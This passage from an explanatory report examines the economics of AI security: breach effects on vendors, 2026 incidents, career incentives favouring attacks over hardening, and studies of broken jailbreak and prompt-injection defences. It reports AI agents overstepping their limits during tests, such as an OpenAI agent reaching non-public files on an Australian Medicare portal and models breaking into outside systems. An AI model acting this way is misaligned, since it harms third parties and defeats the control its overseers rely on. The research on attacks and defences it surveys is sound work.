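Making security visible helps only if customers care about it. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from experiments with internet-connected household devices. In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay* (2020), Johnson and colleagues asked people to choose between devices that differed in price, functions and security label. People were more likely to choose a device with a label than one without, unless the label implied weak security. For two of the labels, people were willing to pay as much for security as for premium functions.

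Those choices were hypothetical, and people often offer more when they don't have to pay. In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (2023), Emami-Naeini and colleagues gave 180 participants a financial reason to state their true price, and they still offered significantly more for devices with better security and privacy. But they valued a second login step after the password least, mainly because they found it inconvenient. Since that step stops many account thefts, customers may pay too little for a useful protection even when they can see it.

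The premium can also be small. *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (Tsai et al., 2011) found that shoppers paid about 60 cents more on a $15 purchase to use a more private shop when privacy practices were easy to compare. The same 4% premium on a $1,500 agent would be $60, far less than the extra $900 that a secure agent costs in the lemons example. A business with valuable data should be willing to pay a higher premium than a shopper buying batteries, but these experiments did not study businesses or AI agents.

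The experiments also gave people labels they had little reason to doubt, and such labels are the hardest thing to provide for an AI agent. Even with an accurate label, customers would pay only to prevent harm they expect to suffer themselves. If hijacking can be expected to cost an email agent's owner $300 a year and the owner's contacts $900, a perfectly informed owner will pay at most about $300 a year extra to prevent it.

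## Does a breach make customers and investors punish the vendor?

Investors usually punish a company slightly when news of an attack or a software flaw comes out. Its share price typically falls by less than 1%, and it is hard to tell whether the loss lasts. Sales also seem to suffer, though the evidence is thinner. No one has shown what the incidents of 2026 cost AI vendors. Many customers have their own reasons to accept insecure AI, and some create the security risks themselves.

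### What a breach reveals

A breach is often the first hard evidence customers get about a product's security. In the lemons example, customers thought an agent had a 50% chance of being secure and would pay $1,500 a year for it. Suppose secure agents have a 10% chance of a breach each year and insecure ones a 40% chance. After a breach, the chance that the agent is secure drops from 50% to 20%, and customers should pay at most $1,200. After a year without a breach, it rises from 50% to 60%, and they can pay up to $1,600.

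On average, a secure vendor could then charge $1,560 the next year and an insecure one $1,440. That $120 premium is less than the extra $900 it costs to provide a secure agent. Customers could learn more from several years of records if the product stayed the same, but AI vendors often replace their models within months.

### How investors react

Economists measure investors' reactions with event studies. They estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, use this to predict the return around the day the breach is announced, and subtract the prediction from the actual return. If the shares were predicted to rise 1.2% but fell 0.3%, the "abnormal return" is −1.5%. Averaging over many companies cancels out much of the effect of unrelated news.

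Some of these studies look at the discovery of flaws. *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (Telang and Wattal, 2007) examined 147 announcements. Vendors lost more stock value if they had no patch ready, were small or faced strong competition. *Do Software Companies Spread Cyber Risk?* (Ottonello and Rizzo, 2024) linked flaws discovered between 2006 and 2023 to the vendors and to the companies that used their software.

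Other studies cover attacks on companies of all kinds. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) uses 776 news reports about US-listed companies from 2012 to 2022. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* (Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues) covers 167 incidents at 73 companies over the same years. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) examines 54 filings in which 36 companies told the US securities regulator about incidents important to investors.

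| Study | Event | Period measured | Average change in share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telang and Wattal | Flaw announced in the vendor's software | Around the announcement | −0.6% |
| Ottonello and Rizzo | Flaw announced in the vendor's software | Three days | −0.22% to −0.27% |
| Ottonello and Rizzo | Flaw announced in software the company uses | Next quarter | −0.6% to −0.8% |
| Ottonello and Rizzo | Attack on the company through such a flaw | Three days | −1.08% to −1.28% |
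| Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali | Report of an attack on the company | Three days | −0.30% |
| Maréchal and colleagues | Report of an incident at the company | Three days | About −0.8% |
| Block | Company's own report of a major incident | Until five trading days after the filing | −3.07% |

Even these small effects are uncertain. Earlier studies often ignored that shares become more volatile around an incident and that the returns of similar companies move together. When Maréchal and colleagues corrected for both, the average fall was small enough to be due to chance. Data breaches stood out, with an average loss of about 1.3%.

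Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found a statistically significant fall in share prices over three days but not over eleven. The estimated eleven-day loss was slightly larger, at 0.39%, so the lack of significance doesn't mean that prices recovered. Over a longer period, more unrelated news affects prices and can hide an effect of this size.

Block's figure is the largest, partly because companies file these reports only for serious incidents. Block also did not subtract overall market movement. Companies worth less than $2 billion lost 7.49% on average, while larger ones gained 0.43%. If the same pattern holds for AI, a breach would hurt a small vendor much more than a large one.

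Losing a small percentage of its value can still cost a vendor a lot of money. A vendor worth $100 billion that expects to lose 0.25% when a flaw becomes public would lose $250 million, so it should be willing to pay up to $25 million to remove a 10% chance of that happening. But suppose 200 companies, each worth $5 billion, use the software and lose 0.7% over the next quarter. Together they lose $7 billion, 28 times the vendor's loss.

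Shares of companies that use the flawed software show no significant reaction in the first three days. Ottonello and Rizzo attribute this to investors being slow to work out which companies use the software. These companies suffered more attacks, invested less and had slower sales growth after a flaw was discovered. The vendor's share price mostly reflects what investors expect the vendor itself to lose, so it gives the vendor little reason to prevent its customers' losses.

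The reaction also depends on what investors already expected. In Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's data, a company's first reported attack cost it 0.79% of its stock value over three days, but later attacks cost only 0.14%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Investors may have already lowered the stock price to allow for more attacks. Even if so, a company with a bad record may have less to lose from the next breach than one with a clean record.

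### Do customers leave?

Sales and deposits show more directly than share prices whether customers leave after a breach, because a share price can also fall when investors worry about repairs, fines or lawsuits. Maréchal and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lending, Minnick and Schorno, in which breached banks lost deposits and other breached companies had large falls in sales. They also cite Kamiya and colleagues (2021), who found slower sales growth after attacks.

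Sales can fall for reasons other than lost trust, though, such as a payment system being down. Customers may also be more forgiving than investors. *Valuing Companies' Data Safety*, a master's thesis by Ferrari, measured customers' reactions by net sales and found them less negative than investors' reactions. Consumers say they would react more harshly than these sales figures suggest. In a survey by the security company Vercara, cited by Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 75% of US consumers said they would stop buying from a brand that had suffered a cyber incident.

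Business customers may respond by protecting themselves instead of leaving. In Ottonello and Rizzo's data, companies exposed to a software flaw became more likely to hire a cybersecurity specialist. If these companies continue to use the flawed software, the vendor keeps its revenue while they pay for part of its mistake.

### AI vendors after the incidents of 2026

OpenAI said on 29 September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. ChatGPT had over 800 million in October 2025, so the summer's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, did not stop OpenAI from growing, though they may still have harmed the company.

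To measure the damage from the incidents, one would need to know how many users OpenAI would have had without them. If it would have had 1.25 billion, the incidents lost it 50 million users even though the total rose. The total also includes people who pay nothing, and it would barely change if a bank cancelled a large contract or a business stayed only because OpenAI offered a discount. Contract renewals and the prices customers actually pay would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish them.

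ChatGPT users also had little reason to leave if they cared only about their own data, because the victims in the Hugging Face attack were outsiders. Users who wanted a safer supplier had no obvious alternative, since Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests.

LiteLLM's breach in March 2026 was different because the malware threatened LiteLLM's own users. Its high download numbers at the end of that month are weak evidence that users still trusted it, because many programs download such software automatically and replacing it takes work. A clearer example of a customer leaving is LiteLLM's own switch from Delve to a competitor after the accusations about Delve's certificates.

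Event studies can't measure how investors react to a breach at a vendor whose shares don't trade publicly. For listed companies, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Jiang and colleagues in which share prices fell less after AI incidents if the company had already disclosed the risk. It also cites evidence that AI providers narrowed gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made the gaps public. Publicity can therefore lead vendors to improve even when no one can measure a loss of customers.

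### How late news weakens the signal

Customers cannot react to a breach they don't know about. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to the securities filings of the companies that provided or deployed the systems. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Many of the incidents were not security breaches, and some were public anyway, but the low rate suggests that customers can't count on companies to tell them about breaches.

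If customers in the lemons example learn of only half the breaches, a year without a reported breach is weaker evidence that a vendor is secure, and the average difference between what secure and insecure vendors can charge shrinks from $120 to about $51. Delayed reporting has a similar effect, because a customer who signed a one-year contract in July can't act on news that arrives in September until the contract comes up for renewal.

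The breach of an Australian Medicare portal shows how such a delay can build up. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a site that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026).

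Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on press reports and OpenAI's own account, gives the sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the breach while reviewing older tests after the Hugging Face attack |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible |
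| 11 September | The agency reads the email |
| 15 September | The agency tells Australia's cyber intelligence service |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |

OpenAI took 84 days to notify the government, and for roughly two-thirds of that time it did not know about the breach. A company that would suffer from the news has less reason both to look for breaches and to report them. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and then give the agency a detailed account, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Waiting for certainty can be sensible, but it also suits a company that would prefer not to announce bad news.

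Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts showing that the Australian government also caused some of the later delay. The public learned of the breach around 24 September, five days before OpenAI announced that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, so that figure is almost no evidence of how people reacted to the breach.

Late disclosure can also cause political problems for a vendor. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, publicly criticised OpenAI's response to a breach that apparently had limited direct effects. A vendor that expects such criticism has a reason to disclose early, but only if it also expects the breach to be discovered.

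### Why customers accept the risk

Even customers who hear about breaches may not demand safer products, because the people who choose an AI tool often don't bear the losses. Suppose an AI agent saves a sales department $300,000 a year after the vendor's fee. It also creates a 5% chance each year of a breach that would cost the company $8 million, an expected loss of $400,000 a year. If that loss comes out of the company's central budget, the department gains $300,000 a year while the company loses an average of $100,000. A manager with a target for adopting AI has even more reason to buy the agent.

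The department also has a reason to consult the security team late. A three-month review before the purchase would cost it $75,000 in savings. If the review comes after the company signs a one-year contract, the company owes the $150,000 fee whether or not it uses the agent. Keeping the agent is then worth $450,000, slightly more than the expected loss, so the company no longer gains by following the security team's advice to reject it.

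Security teams get the blame for a breach but little credit for the time an AI agent saves, so they may reject tools that are worth the risk. Staff may then use AI tools without approval (known as "shadow AI"), and the security team cannot set permissions or keep logs for those tools.

The best-known figures on these problems come from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026*, which puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, 12% more than the year before. The Ponemon Institute did the research with IBM, which sells security products. The news site Cybersecurity Dive reports that the study covered 602 organisations in 16 countries that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Shadow AI was involved in 43% of security incidents, more than double the share a year earlier. More than two-thirds of the organisations had no process to limit it.

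In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), about one in five organisations reported an attack on their AI models or applications. Of these, 92% lacked proper controls on who and what could access their AI. Across the whole sample, only 40% used access controls on AI models and data. If both figures refer to the same controls, about 31% of the organisations without them had an AI-related breach, compared with 4% of those with them. Hindsight may explain some of that gap, because companies are more likely to call their controls inadequate just after a breach.

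The attackers often got in through connected services, vulnerable applications or badly configured cloud systems. Incident rates were similar whether organisations used open-source AI or bought it from a vendor. Both findings make it harder for a customer to know whether to blame the vendor. If an agent follows a hidden instruction and leaks a mailbox, the vendor can point out that the customer gave the agent access to it.

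A customer who does blame the vendor may still stay because switching is expensive. In the sales department's case, suppose a safer agent would halve the chance of a breach, saving the company $200,000 a year in expected losses, but moving to it would cost $500,000. The move would take two and a half years to pay for itself, and by then both vendors would probably have replaced their models several times. If the department has to pay for the move while the company gets the benefit, the department has no financial reason to switch.

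The contract can weaken the vendor's incentives further. If it limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, the vendor would pay at most $150,000 of the $8 million loss, or about 2%. A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher limit, but the department that wants the agent quickly has little reason to delay the purchase over a clause that protects someone else's budget.

### The Binance theft

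In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal Binance AI tool. These steps helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on Binance's wallets, according to *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026).

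Security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element of the hack was the victim's use of AI. Fake recruiters and tampered software are old tricks, but an AI tool that can act inside a company gives an intruder another way to exploit the access of the people who use it. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames staff who let AI write their code.

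Externalities don't explain this case well. Binance said it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October, which suggests that the exchange bore most of the direct loss. With billions of dollars of its own at stake, it had a strong reason to protect its wallets. It may have underestimated the danger, as OpenAI seems to have done before the Hugging Face attack. Or its engineers may have benefited from working faster while the exchange bore the risk, but showing this would require evidence of how Binance rewarded them. Customer pressure on AI vendors probably wouldn't have done much to prevent the theft, because Binance itself decided what its AI tool could access.

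## Why do research careers reward capability and attacks over hardening?

Customers and investors seldom insist on hardening, so much depends on whether researchers and engineers choose to work on it. They can usually earn more money and recognition by making models more capable. Within security research, attacks are easier to publish than defences, because a single success is enough to prove that an attack works and can discredit the defence it breaks. Lab employees who report a weakness may also worry about their jobs.

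### How much research goes into security

Security is a small part of AI research. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on AI models and defences against them. By some counts, it makes up less than 1% of academic AI research, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), which drew on a workshop of experts. Researchers at Georgetown University estimated that the broader field of AI safety makes up 2% of AI research, Semafor reported in 2024.

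The share of safety papers has grown since then. At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine-learning conferences, it rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026 (not counting NeurIPS 2026). About two-thirds of the safety papers from those years were on subjects such as how models work inside. Papers on resistance to attack, attempts to break models, and safeguards made up about 1.4% of all accepted papers. These figures are approximate because a language model sorted the papers by title and abstract.

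Money, staff and computing power are harder to compare, because companies rarely publish a breakdown. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders write that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on building AI tools in 2025 and expected to spend $650 billion in 2026 (2026, *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*). Some of that money presumably paid for security, but outsiders can't tell how much.

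In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. It broke up the team the following year. OpenAI disbanded the team's successor, Mission Alignment, in February 2026 after 16 months, according to The Next Web. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, has argued for embedding safety work in the rest of the company's research instead of keeping it separate.

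In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, including those from hacking. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said strong researchers still led each area and reported to its head of safety, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Although most of these teams worked more on safety than on security, a young researcher who sees specialist teams form and break up may decide that capability work offers a steadier career.

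### What companies pay for

Meta reportedly offered $250 million over four years to an AI researcher who had co-founded a start-up that trained AI agents to use computers. The same amount would buy at least 2,500 unpublished software flaws for testing AI models, at up to $100,000 each.

The famous job offers have gone to people who build more capable systems, and people choosing a speciality notice the largest rewards as well as the average ones. A single exceptional offer doesn't show that capability researchers generally earn more than equally skilled security researchers. Establishing that would take salary data for both groups, which labs don't usually publish.

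High pay in industry also draws people out of universities. Schneier and Sanders cite a 2025 analysis of nearly seven million papers that modelled researchers' likelihood of moving to industry the next year. Highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move than ten-year veterans with average citation counts. This matters for security because companies have less reason than universities to pay for defences that rivals can copy.

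Researchers value being able to publish as well as pay. Schneier and Sanders also cite evidence that industry jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20% lower than similar jobs that forbid it. If a job with publication rights pays $300,000, an equally attractive job without them would have to pay about $375,000. Hardening work often stays secret, because a detailed description of a company's defences can help attackers. If a lab pays a security engineer who can't publish the same salary as a researcher who can, the engineer's job is therefore less attractive. The difference may be small at frontier labs, which keep much of their capability research secret too.

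### Credit for a breach that did not happen

A manager can see a gain in capability almost immediately. Suppose an engineer raises a model's score on a 1,000-question benchmark from 70% to 76%. The test may take an afternoon, and a rise that large is unlikely to be luck.

Suppose another engineer halves the chance of a serious breach, from 10% a year to 5%. The manager initially thinks it equally likely that the work halved the risk and that it did nothing. After a year without a breach, the manager should put the chance that it helped at 51%. After ten such years, the figure would be only 63%, and the lab would have replaced the system many times by then. A breach in the first year would lower the figure to 33%, so one unlucky breach would lower the manager's opinion of good work far more than a quiet year would raise it.

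Tests can make some hardening work visible sooner. When Anthropic publishes the success rate of prompt injection against its browser agent, the people who lowered that rate can cite it as a result of their work. It is harder to measure the work of someone who separates a lab's research systems from each other or removes unneeded access to model weights. Even a good test score is less durable than a benchmark gain, because a new kind of attack can get past the same defenses.

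### Counting attacks and defences

Security researchers who want credit can get it faster by breaking something. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026), Youqian Zhang of Hong Kong Polytechnic University tries to measure how far the field leans towards attacks. Zhang took 16 papers that organise existing research on a topic in AI security and sorted the works they cite by main contribution. Works that exploit a weakness counted as attacks, and works that prevent or detect attacks, or limit their harm, counted as defences. Zhang left out surveys, benchmarks and papers with no clear main contribution.

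After removing duplicates, Zhang had 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attacks for each defence. The balance varied greatly by topic.

| Topic of the review | Attack papers | Defence papers | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks by someone who sees only a model's outputs | 172 | 5 | 34.4 |
| Inferring private data from a model | 45 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Finding out whether a language model trained on a given text | 43 | 8 | 5.4 |
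| Copying a model by taking physical measurements of its hardware | 70 | 16 | 4.4 |
| Speech and speaker recognition | 39 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Extracting models from phones and other devices | 30 | 26 | 1.2 |
| Filters against jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals) | 35 | 58 | 0.6 |
| Proofs that small changes to an input cannot change the answer | 19 | 162 | 0.1 |

Attacks outnumber defences in 12 of the 16 reviews according to Zhang's list of counts, although the text gives 11. The exceptions mostly cover a particular kind of defence, so they cite many defence papers. The most lopsided reviews cover a particular kind of attack. The overall ratio of attacks to defences therefore depends heavily on which reviews Zhang included. It is 1.4 with duplicates left in, but dropping the first review in the table would lower that to 1.1, and dropping the last would raise it to 1.9.

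Zhang also counted papers in 21 surveys and could calculate the ratio of attack papers to defence papers for 15 of them. The average was 2.15, but averaging ratios exaggerates the imbalance. One survey with four attacks per defence and another with four defences per attack would average more than two, even if the totals were equal. Adding up the papers in the 15 surveys gives about 1.7 attacks per defence. The ratios in four surveys on language models ranged from 0.8 to 5.1.

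Among the works that the 16 reviews cite, security conferences and journals published 2.1 attacks per defence, while AI ones published 1.12. The four leading security conferences each published between 1.95 and 3.5 attacks per defence. Four large AI conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, published slightly more defences than attacks. One possible reason is that reviewers at AI conferences are used to judging new methods, and a defence looks like one. Computer-vision conferences were the exception among AI venues, with 4.6 to 17 attacks per defence.

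The gap opened around 2016 and was widest in 2021. It seems to narrow after 2022, but Zhang warns that recent work is underrepresented because reviews take years to cite it. Paper counts also don't measure how long each project took. If a defence paper takes three times as long as an attack paper, a field with 1.24 attack papers per defence paper still spends more than twice as much time on defence.

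### Easy tests for attacks, hard tests for defences

Zhang argues that the imbalance is not only in the number of papers, because reviewers also hold attacks and defences to different standards. An attack only has to work against one version of one model in favourable conditions, whereas a defence has to work across many models and types of data, resist attackers who adapt to it, and leave the model fast and accurate.

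Federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data, is one example. Each participant sends updates to the shared model, and some attacks reconstruct private data from those updates. These attacks often work best when each update comes from a single training example, but real systems usually combine many examples in each update. Readers may therefore think the threat is more serious than it is. A defence has to work in realistic settings as well as the single-example one.

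Attack and defence papers face different standards partly because they make different kinds of claim. An attack paper claims that the attack works in at least one case, while a defence paper claims, at least implicitly, that no attack within certain limits will work. If researchers try 20 independent ways to break a defence, each with a 5% chance of working, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds and gives them an attack paper. The defence's chance of surviving is 36% after those 20 attempts and falls to about 5% once researchers have tried 60.

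A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of attacks. But Zhang cites research showing that methods with such guarantees often don't scale to larger, more realistic models. The guarantee also covers only predefined attacks, such as small changes to an image.

Zhang gives other reasons why attacks are easier to publish. Researchers can apply a known technique to each new model and call the result new. Some attacks need only ordinary laboratory equipment, while the matching defence requires a chip company to redesign its hardware. An attack can also seem to reveal something lasting about how models work, even after the attack stops working, while readers tend to see a defence as a temporary fix.

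Zhang calls for realistic tests of defences, clearer routes from research to products, and institutional support for people who reduce known risks, but leaves the design of a specific reward for defence work to future research. The paper's evidence fits the idea that publication incentives favour attacks, but Zhang didn't compare how often journals and conferences reject attack and defence papers. Researchers might submit fewer defences because good ones are hard to find.

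### Published defences that failed

The history of broken defences suggests that research careers reward hardening less in large part because it is difficult. In 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences against manipulated images from papers accepted at ICLR that year. They broke six completely and one partly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues got around all 13 defences they studied, which came from three leading AI conferences.

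Defences for language models had the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a team that included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team adapted general attack methods to each defence, and more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences in an online competition.

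| Study | Defences tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | Broke 6 completely and 1 partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | Got around all 13 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | 12 | Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most |

For most of the 12 defences, the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the defences relied on extra instructions or markings in the model's input. Against these two, standard attacks from a fixed set succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to them succeeded more than 95%.

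Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they were testing whether a defence could fail, not how much computing power it would take to break. An attacker with less might do worse. They also tested each defence alone, while companies often combine several. People who set out to break defences may choose weak ones, or publish only when they succeed, so published results probably make defences in general look worse than they are.

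Companies can do better than these results suggest when they keep improving a defence, as Anthropic has with its browser agent. Anthropic can update its safeguards after each round of attacks, whereas the defence in a published paper is fixed. Its researchers can also use details of the model that a university team may not have.

Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three studies in the table, and by the third he was working at Anthropic. A researcher can evidently build a successful career by testing other people's defences. His involvement in all three may also mean that few people have the skill or time to test defences well.

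### Why authors test their own defences gently

Nasr and colleagues criticise two common ways of testing defences for language models. Researchers run either a fixed collection of old attacks or a standard automated attack with a small computing budget, without adapting it to the defence. A defence can do well on either test and still fail against an attacker who has studied how it works.

Researchers have a reason to stop at an easy test. Suppose nine out of ten new defences would pass an easy test but fail a hard one. Researchers who used the easy test could publish all ten, while those who used the hard test could publish only one, after spending more time and computing power on each defence.

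Researchers who test their own defences gently run the risk that someone may later break them in public. If a rival is certain to test every published defence properly, gentle testing still benefits an author as long as a public failure harms them less than a paper helps them. If rivals test only half of published defences, the harm would have to be twice the benefit to change that choice. In most fields of research, an author whose method stops working keeps the paper and the job it helped them win.

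Peer reviewers can't easily find the weaknesses in a proposed defence. They usually have several papers to judge and little time, while designing a new attack on a single defence can be a research project in itself. It is much easier to check that the authors ran the usual benchmark. A reviewer who does break the defence may get no public credit for reporting it in the review, but could publish the attack as a paper later.

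Inventors may also find it difficult to imagine how their own defences could fail, even when they have every reason to look. Most of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 came from researchers who had tried to adapt attacks to their own methods but missed the ones that worked. Paying a second team to attack a defence before publication would address both this difficulty and careless or self-serving testing.

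### Defences that never reach a product

Even a sound defence brings its inventor little recognition outside academia if no company uses it. In a 2023 study, Jaron Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers about why companies did not adopt defences against attacks on machine learning. They found three main barriers: employers gave staff little motivation or training to deal with such attacks, staff couldn't judge how much risk their own systems faced, and their organisations rewarded other goals.

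*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* reached a similar conclusion that year. It described many of the barriers to secure AI as social and cultural, and security as often a secondary concern for organisations that adopt machine learning. It also criticised researchers for concentrating on a few types of attack that might not resemble real threats, and companies have little use for defences against attacks they never expect to face.

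Zhang adds technical reasons from more recent reviews. A defence against one threat can make another worse. For example, training a model to resist manipulated inputs can make its private training data easier to infer. Some defences against leaks in federated learning are simple to add, but someone has to tune them for each system or the model becomes much less useful. University researchers have little reason to do this engineering work because it seldom leads to a paper, and companies have a reason only if they think the risk is serious.

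Some companies may already use good defences without publishing them. One review that Zhang cites found no public sign that industry defends against several ways of extracting models from devices. The defences could be missing or secret. If many are secret, paper counts underestimate the work on defence, but other companies still can't learn from that work.

Better research would not help much where companies leave out ordinary precautions that are already available. Most organisations in IBM's 2026 survey, for example, left out access controls.

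### Does the field need more attacks first?

Researchers who mainly attack systems have a good answer to Zhang, whose paper discusses it. Nobody can build a reliable defence without knowing how a system fails, so a new field may need many attacks before it needs many defences. Weak defences can harm users by giving them false confidence. Attack research can also show that a threat is smaller than people thought, as one review of leaks from federated learning did.

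Developers also use attacks to improve their products directly, as OpenAI did when it retrained its Atlas agent. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an attack paper, gave developers more information about 12 defences than the original tests had.

Zhang replies that researchers have already studied some areas well, including manipulated images and model copying. If the imbalance came only from early exploration, it should have shrunk as the field matured, but it grew between 2017 and 2022. That argument is weaker for AI agents, which gained new tools and weaknesses as companies released them. For agents, another attack may still be more useful than another untested defence, especially if the attacker works with a developer who can act on the result.

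Demand from employers may correct some of the imbalance. In Ottonello and Rizzo's data, companies that used flawed software became more likely to hire a cybersecurity specialist. The incidents of 2026 also gave frontier labs urgent reasons to recruit people who can contain models and monitor agents. If this demand raises pay for security work, more people should move into it, but pay for capability work may rise just as fast. Employers that have suffered a breach also tend to need people who can apply known precautions quickly, so their hiring does little for a researcher who wants to spend three years on a new kind of defence.

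### The risk of raising concerns inside a lab

People who work at a lab often learn about its weaknesses before anyone else. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 Democrats in the US House of Representatives. According to the letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives before the attack on Hugging Face that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The exchange shows how an employee who raises a security concern can become an obstacle to a launch.

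Current and former OpenAI staff had complained before about how such concerns were treated. When the policy researcher Miles Brundage left in 2024, he wrote that AI companies don't necessarily give safety and security the attention they deserve "by default" (Fortune, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks of advanced AI (Fortune, 2024).

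That year OpenAI also dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said a memo he had written about the company's weak protection against foreign spies had contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI said his security concerns were not the reason.

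A larger dispute began in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside testing organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

OpenAI said that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not publish the details (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

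The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Their joint letter with Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says she had received the access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. It says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. The letter says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

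OpenAI reportedly also checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with an outside safety researcher. The company suspected them of leaking model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The three say they never shared confidential information with outsiders. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy, so they are weak evidence for either side.

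Without the details of OpenAI's investigation, outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified. A lab has good reasons to be strict about information. Police had recently arrested another OpenAI employee for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. But rules meant to stop spying can also prevent warnings from reaching outside experts, even if nobody intends that.

Colleagues may become more cautious whichever side is right. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 2% chance that raising a security concern will get them fired, and that losing the job would cost them $2 million in pay and shares. The expected cost is $40,000. If the warning has a 5% chance of preventing $10 million in damage, it is worth $500,000 to society, but the employee gets almost none of that. If a colleague's dismissal raises the employee's estimate of the risk to 10%, their expected cost rises to $200,000.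 The warning is still worth more than that to society, but fewer employees will be willing to give it.

Korbak and colleagues, who have an obvious interest in showing that their dismissals did harm, write that former coworkers at OpenAI have become afraid to speak. But their letter also says that 394 employees signed a petition in 2026 calling for work on ways to slow the automation of AI research. Signing alongside hundreds of others is less risky for each person than disclosing a weakness in a particular test, which only two or three people may know about.

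The three researchers asked OpenAI to give outside auditors the access it had promised and to state clearly how staff may work with them. Clear rules would help even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the researchers, because an employee who knows what they may tell an auditor can report a weakness without guessing whether the conversation will count as a leak.

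## Would liability and insurance make companies invest more in security?

If companies had to pay for the harm their breaches cause to outsiders, they would have a reason to spend more on security. Even partial liability could make a large difference. Liability works less well when victims cannot trace the harm, prove its cause or collect damages. Insurers could strengthen the incentive by inspecting companies and charging careful ones less, but most have not yet made clear whether their ordinary policies cover AI losses.

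### Three rules for who pays

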